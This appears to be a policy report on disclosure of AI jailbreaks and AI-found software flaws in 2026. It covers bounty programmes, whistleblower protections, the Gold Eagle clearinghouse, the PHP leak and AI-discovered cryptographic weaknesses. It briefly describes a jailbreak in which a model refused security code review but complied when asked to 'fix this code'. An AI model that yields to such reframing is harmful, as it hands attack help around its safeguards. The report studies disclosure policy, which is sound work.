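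Hacking jailbreaks got a programme later. In May 2026, Anthropic's reward policy for flaws in its own software excluded jailbreaks and gave an email address for reporting them. On June 30, when Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also announced a HackerOne programme for hacking jailbreaks of that model. It said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Under the procedures Anthropic has described, a report would go roughly as follows:

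1. The researcher submits the jailbreak through HackerOne.
2. Anthropic's staff check that it works and judge how serious it is, for which the company has drafted a severity scale.
3. They work on a safeguard, starting immediately if the jailbreak belongs to the most severe class.
4. If Anthropic considers the jailbreak significant, it notifies the US government and lets officials test the new safeguard.

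Public authorities are not involved until the fourth step, and Anthropic decides which reports reach it. Anthropic classed Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 as minor. If Amazon's researchers had reported the bypass only through this process, officials might never have learned of the finding that led them to restrict the model.

The programme also competes with other buyers. Searchlight Cyber thought brokers might have paid $500,000 for its WordPress flaw, and a universal jailbreak of a strong model could help an attacker find many such flaws. So a reward on the scale of Anthropic's biology programme would appeal mainly to people who wanted to report the jailbreak anyway.

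Some researchers go straight to the public. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, describes how Anthropic responded to one who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company examined the researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous material.

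### Telling the government before a fix

The software custom allows a researcher to involve a government body before a patch exists. CISA, for example, helps researchers and software makers coordinate but cannot take a product off the market. In June 2026, Amazon at first followed the custom by notifying Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive then told officials who had the power to take a product off the market, and they used it the next day, three days after Fable 5's launch. Project Zero would have waited longer before publishing even a flaw that attackers were already using.

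Amazon may not have planned it that way. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, the company was responding to a request and could hardly have left out its most important finding.

A finder can also have good reasons to speak up before the developer has a fix. Officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used the bypass, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune. If a finder had evidence of such use and kept quiet until the fix was ready, the government would lose days in which it could warn victims or look for the attackers.

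A researcher may have agreed to keep a flaw confidential. Anthropic's policy on flaws in its software asks researchers not to tell any third party about a flaw until the company gives written permission. Read literally, "any third party" includes CISA. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but the policy sets no deadline for fixing the flaw or giving permission. Anthropic also promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but it reserves the right to decide who has done so. The policy would be better if it exempted confidential reports to a public authority.

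Fixed deadlines are harder to apply to jailbreaks than to ordinary software flaws. A patch normally removes a software flaw, but a model may refuse a prompt 99 times and answer it on the hundredth, so the researcher and the developer can disagree about whether the problem is fixed. Some jailbreaks may also have no good fix, because defenders need to make the same requests. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on vulnerability disclosure, took this view of Amazon's finding. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but agreed when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps.

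But a developer can change a hosted model on its own servers, without waiting for millions of customers to install a patch. Anthropic trained and deployed its new classifier within 18 days in June. A deadline of about a month therefore seems reasonable for many jailbreaks, perhaps with a coordinator who could extend it if publication would help attackers more than defenders.

A finder who wants an independent opinion in the meantime could send the report to UK AISI, which tests models but can't withdraw them. Formally, the same is true of CAISI, but it belongs to the department that issued the June order, so a researcher might reasonably worry about where the report would go next.

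### Legal protection for employees

Employees can see things that no outside tester can, such as an alarm that nobody investigated. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

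Lawmakers have since adopted some of these ideas:

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
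| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or power to investigate | The employer, the AI Office or national authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the employer |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Protection for AI Act reports since August 2, 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |

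SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for employees' warnings. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and report to its directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the warning contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning.

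The protection is narrow, however. An engineer who works on computing infrastructure and comes across a cover-up is probably not a covered employee. The danger must also involve a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as narrowly here as in its incident rules. Someone at OpenAI who wanted to tell the attorney general about the Hugging Face attack might have struggled to show that it qualified. California's older whistleblower law could have been more useful, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to OpenAI saying that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime".

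The AI Office opened its online whistleblowing tool in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language and lets officials ask an anonymous sender follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Someone in San Francisco can use the tool, but European employment protections would be of little help if an American employer fired them. The company may also be able to work out who sent an anonymous report if only six people knew about the incident.

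The bipartisan federal bill would protect far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it, and Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. Like the bills on frontier models, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law first.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the three allegedly gave confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

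*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the three fired employees as involved in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR, one of the outside evaluators in that investigation, published a detailed report in late August. On September 9, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit. When the three were fired, it was therefore already a political question how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to METR.

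The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and nobody had given him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

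OpenAI replied on October 9 that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and called the matter a breach of trust. It did not say what the three researchers had shared or which policy each had broken.

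Both accounts could be largely true. Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR, and he may still have sent it something he wasn't allowed to send. Records of a real attack can contain stolen passwords, another company's data or details of unfixed flaws, so OpenAI has good reasons to control who shares them. But OpenAI investigated its own employees and kept the evidence private, so outsiders cannot check whether the violations were serious or just a pretext.

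The uncertainty may matter more to the remaining colleagues than who was right. They know that a man whose work included talking to an evaluator lost his job over how he did it, but they may not know what he did wrong, so the safest response is to tell evaluators less. The three researchers warned of this effect in their letter and said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. The effect would be hard to measure because nobody records the warnings that employees decide not to give.

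The new laws do little to protect this kind of contact. SB 53 can protect employees who report a danger to the attorney general or to a manager with authority over them, but it doesn't protect reports to METR, because METR is a private non-profit. The researchers could still have a claim if they had raised a catastrophic risk internally and OpenAI fired them partly for that. But an evaluator depends on many ordinary conversations, and most of them are about much less serious issues.

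A contract, such as Anthropic's agreement with METR, can cover those conversations better than a whistleblower law can. A company could also list what staff must leave out, such as working passwords, and name someone to decide unclear cases within a day. Other developers will soon have to decide what their staff may tell the external safety auditors that the White House wants developers to hire.

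## Telling governments about the flaws that models find, July to December 2026

Researchers and employees mostly warn about the model itself. A model that can hack also finds flaws in other people's software, and whoever runs it has to decide whom to tell first. In July 2026 the US government opened a clearinghouse to coordinate such findings. That autumn, AI-assisted discoveries in the programming language PHP and in the mathematics of encryption became public in very different ways.

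### Coordinated disclosure and the backlog

Coordinated disclosure is the software industry's custom of reporting flaws privately first and publishing them later. A reported flaw gets an entry in CVE, an international catalogue, and usually a severity score out of 10. If other companies build the same code into their products, the maker may tell them about the flaw early, on condition that they keep it secret until they all publish on the same day. This period of secrecy is called an embargo.

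This works as long as makers can fix flaws about as fast as people report them. Fixing had become the harder part for Project Glasswing's partners by June. HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* describes the same bottleneck, although the company sells help with it.

Suppose the volunteers behind an open-source program can check and fix 10 reports a week, and AI models start to produce 50. The backlog grows by 40 a week, so a report that arrives after *t* weeks will wait about

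40*t* / 10 = 4*t* weeks

Flaws reported as early as the fourth week would not be patched within a 90-day deadline. The finder would have to either publish an unpatched flaw or wait past the deadline.

Removing duplicates helps somewhat. If 20 of the 50 weekly reports are duplicates from companies that scanned the same code with similar models, the backlog grows half as fast without them. Ranking reports by severity helps more. If only five of the reports are serious, the volunteers can fix those in the week they arrive and let the others wait.

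Long waits have also become riskier, because someone else with a similar model may find the same flaw in the meantime. Publishing a patch then starts a race between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and users installing the patch, as it did with WordPress in July.

### The US clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury secretary 30 days, until July 2, to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The text in the Federal Register tells him to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse has four main tasks:

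- coordinating scans, so that participants don't waste effort searching the same code;
- finding flaws and checking that they are real;
- ranking them, so that the most urgent get fixed first;
- coordinating the fixes and the distribution of patches.

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on July 14 as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source software providers also take part. The order contains no explanation of why the Treasury leads, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been discussing Mythos with the banks since the spring.

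The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws and coordinate checks of scans. It gave no figures and named no participating companies. The programme uses agencies' existing powers and budgets, so it can help makers decide which flaws to fix but can't order them to fix any.

Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. That seems about right, because in the example above ranking protects users from the worst flaws, but the volunteers still fix only 10 a week.

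### Compulsory reporting in the EU and China

The EU and China already require software makers to report some flaws to the government:

| | US: Gold Eagle | EU: Cyber Resilience Act | China: 2021 vulnerability rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since July 14, 2026 | Reporting duties since September 11, 2026 | Since September 1, 2021 |
| Who must report | Nobody | Makers of products with digital elements | Makers of network products |
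| Which flaws | Whatever participants share | Those that attackers are actively exploiting | Any flaw the maker learns of in its product |
| Deadline | None | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix being available | Two days |
| Who receives the report | The clearinghouse | A national response team and ENISA | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

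The European duty would not cover most of the flaws that AI models find, because it does not require anyone to report a flaw that the maker fixes before anyone uses it in an attack. The Act's other main duties, including those on handling vulnerabilities, apply from December 11, 2027.

The Chinese rules cover flaws that nobody has exploited or fixed. They also generally bar researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has a patch, and from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation other than the maker. A Chinese researcher who used an AI model to find a flaw in an American program could therefore tell the program's maker but not CISA.

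The government has also pressed companies to tell it about flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba followed normal coordinated disclosure by privately reporting the Log4Shell flaw to the foundation that maintains the affected logging software. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too.

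### The temptation to keep a flaw

A government that learns of a flaw before the public can warn its own agencies, but it can also use the flaw to break into foreign computers. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's reporting rules probably explained an increase in Chinese state hackers' use of zero-days. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think-tank, traced how flaws reported under those rules could reach bodies linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Neither Microsoft nor the two researchers could link a particular report to a particular attack.

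The United States has also been tempted to keep flaws secret. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company only in early 2017, after someone had stolen the agency's attack code. Microsoft released a patch in March. The thieves published the code in April, and in May other hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted hospitals across England. Later that year the White House published the rules of its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work.

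The NSA has a role in Gold Eagle too. Section 2(d) gives the clearinghouse the job of getting flaws fixed, which implies telling the makers, but it sets no deadline for telling them and doesn't forbid an agency to use a flaw in the meantime. In 2023, dozens of European experts raised a similar objection to the Cyber Resilience Act, warning that governments could misuse reports of flaws for surveillance and that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract thieves.

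A company that finds a flaw can largely avoid the problem by telling the maker no later than it tells the government. An agency could still use the flaw for a few weeks, but it couldn't delay the patch by keeping quiet. This works only if the maker can fix the flaw, which was true for PHP but not for the cryptography.

### The PHP leak in October

Most websites run on PHP. Security researchers who had audited its code with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web. On October 20, before the planned announcement, a post about the flaws leaked on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Deniz (2026), in *php2shell*, a developer's account of the emergency, describes both flaws:

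- If a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could keep half-prepared data and use it later. In one common setup, an attacker could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran.
- If a fatal error came at the wrong moment, PHP could keep pointing to memory from an earlier request, and the next request would then use that memory.

Either could let an anonymous attacker run code on the server. The official severity score was 9.2 out of 10, compared with 10 in the leaked post. PHP's developers advised people to take their websites down until a patch was ready, and released one on October 21. Websites on versions older than 8.2 were harder to protect, because the developers no longer supported those versions and published only minimal source-code fixes for some of them.

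Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaw before it was patched. Irei (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, and asks whether the industry overreacted.

The attacks turned out to be small. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on decoy servers by October 26. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria wrote that day that he had seen no evidence of real breaches, and that the public exploits he knew of didn't work. Two security firms apparently had working exploits but kept them private. One researcher, however, used the flaws to break into an unpatched server holding a $2,000 Bitcoin prize. It took him about 19 hours, and he then published his method.

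The flaws were hard to exploit, which gave defenders time, and Sanabria thought the publicity might have helped them get the support they needed to patch quickly. The low number of attacks therefore doesn't prove that the alarm was excessive. But the leak made the first day much worse than necessary. Under the original plan, the public would have learned of the flaws and received the patch at the same time, and few websites would have had a reason to shut down.

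A clearinghouse could have helped rank the PHP flaws above less urgent work, but more people would then have known about them before the patch was out.

### The published lattice results

Encryption protects bank logins, private messages and software updates. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that today's computers can't solve in a reasonable time but a large quantum computer could. Governments have therefore been moving to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers as well. Several of these rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

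On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results found by an internal Claude model. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. The computer-checked proofs were public, so outside cryptographers could study the results directly.

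A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum standards. It expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. The panel's assessment is also dated November, so its members had probably seen the work before publication. NIST, which sets the standards, reached a similar view on December 3.

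### The secret findings about deployed cryptography

Two days after the lattice papers came out, US officials disclosed that AI companies had privately told them about other discoveries, which affect cryptography already in use. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, December 2, the NSA (2026) called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of classified and military systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance also listed encryption methods to find and remove, including some that many websites use.

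The two messages are compatible, but it's easy to see why they caused confusion. A common rule of thumb, from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, compares three periods. An organisation is already late if

time to switch + time the data must stay secret > time until someone can break the old system

If a ministry needs five years to switch encryption and its files must stay secret for another ten, an attack that becomes practical in 12 years is already a problem, because spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. The algorithms that check a device's built-in software are also hard to replace, so equipment bought today may need new hardware. Some of the urgency predated the discoveries. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's own programme already had a deadline of January 1.

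Eight technology companies, including Apple, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call on December 2. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that he had been briefed and that people should "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected. RSA and elliptic curves are the two main older families of cryptography. The *Financial Times* later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA.

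US officials had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. It too saw no immediate threat. This second opinion was useful but not fully independent, because the centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they were the source. Each had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models "in recent months". They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay,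 2026), a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by then.

The timing had made the confusion worse. On Monday the public read about a new attack on some lattice problems, and on Wednesday officials urged a faster move to standards that mostly rely on lattices. Anyone who assumed both announcements concerned the same discovery would have concluded that the government was recommending broken algorithms.

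### Comparing the three disclosures

| | PHP flaws | Lattice results | Weaknesses in deployed cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known recipient | PHP's developers | Probably the expert panel | US government |
| First public word | Leak on October 20 | Papers on November 30 | Official warning on December 2 |
| Technical details | Public | Public, with proofs | Secret |
| Who could check the finding | Any expert | Any expert | Governments and people they or the companies briefed |
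| Remedy | A patch, one day after the leak | None needed for the current standards | New algorithms, which can take years to install |

Telling the government first was more reasonable for the cryptography than it would have been for PHP. No single company makes the mathematics, so nobody could have written a patch. If the companies had published their methods, attackers could have worked on them while banks, hospitals and equipment makers were still replacing the old algorithms.

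Secrecy still has drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST's December 3 statement names no algorithms, and that the experts who know more are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He found the NSA the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust it. Without those names, a company with ten old systems and money to replace three this year can't tell which three matter most.

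Without the discovery dates, outsiders also can't calculate how long the NSA knew about the weaknesses before it warned anyone. During that time, it could have used them to read foreign messages. No public evidence shows that it did, and its warning encourages people to abandon the affected algorithms.

The lattice papers show how outsiders can check a discovery made by AI, though publishing them was easier because their results broke no current standard. The companies could ask a similar panel to examine the secret findings in confidence and publish its conclusions. They could also name the affected algorithms and key sizes without describing the attack, although a rival laboratory with a strong model would then know where to look. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

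For now they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. They plan to replace the old algorithms in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They have not set a date for publishing the details.
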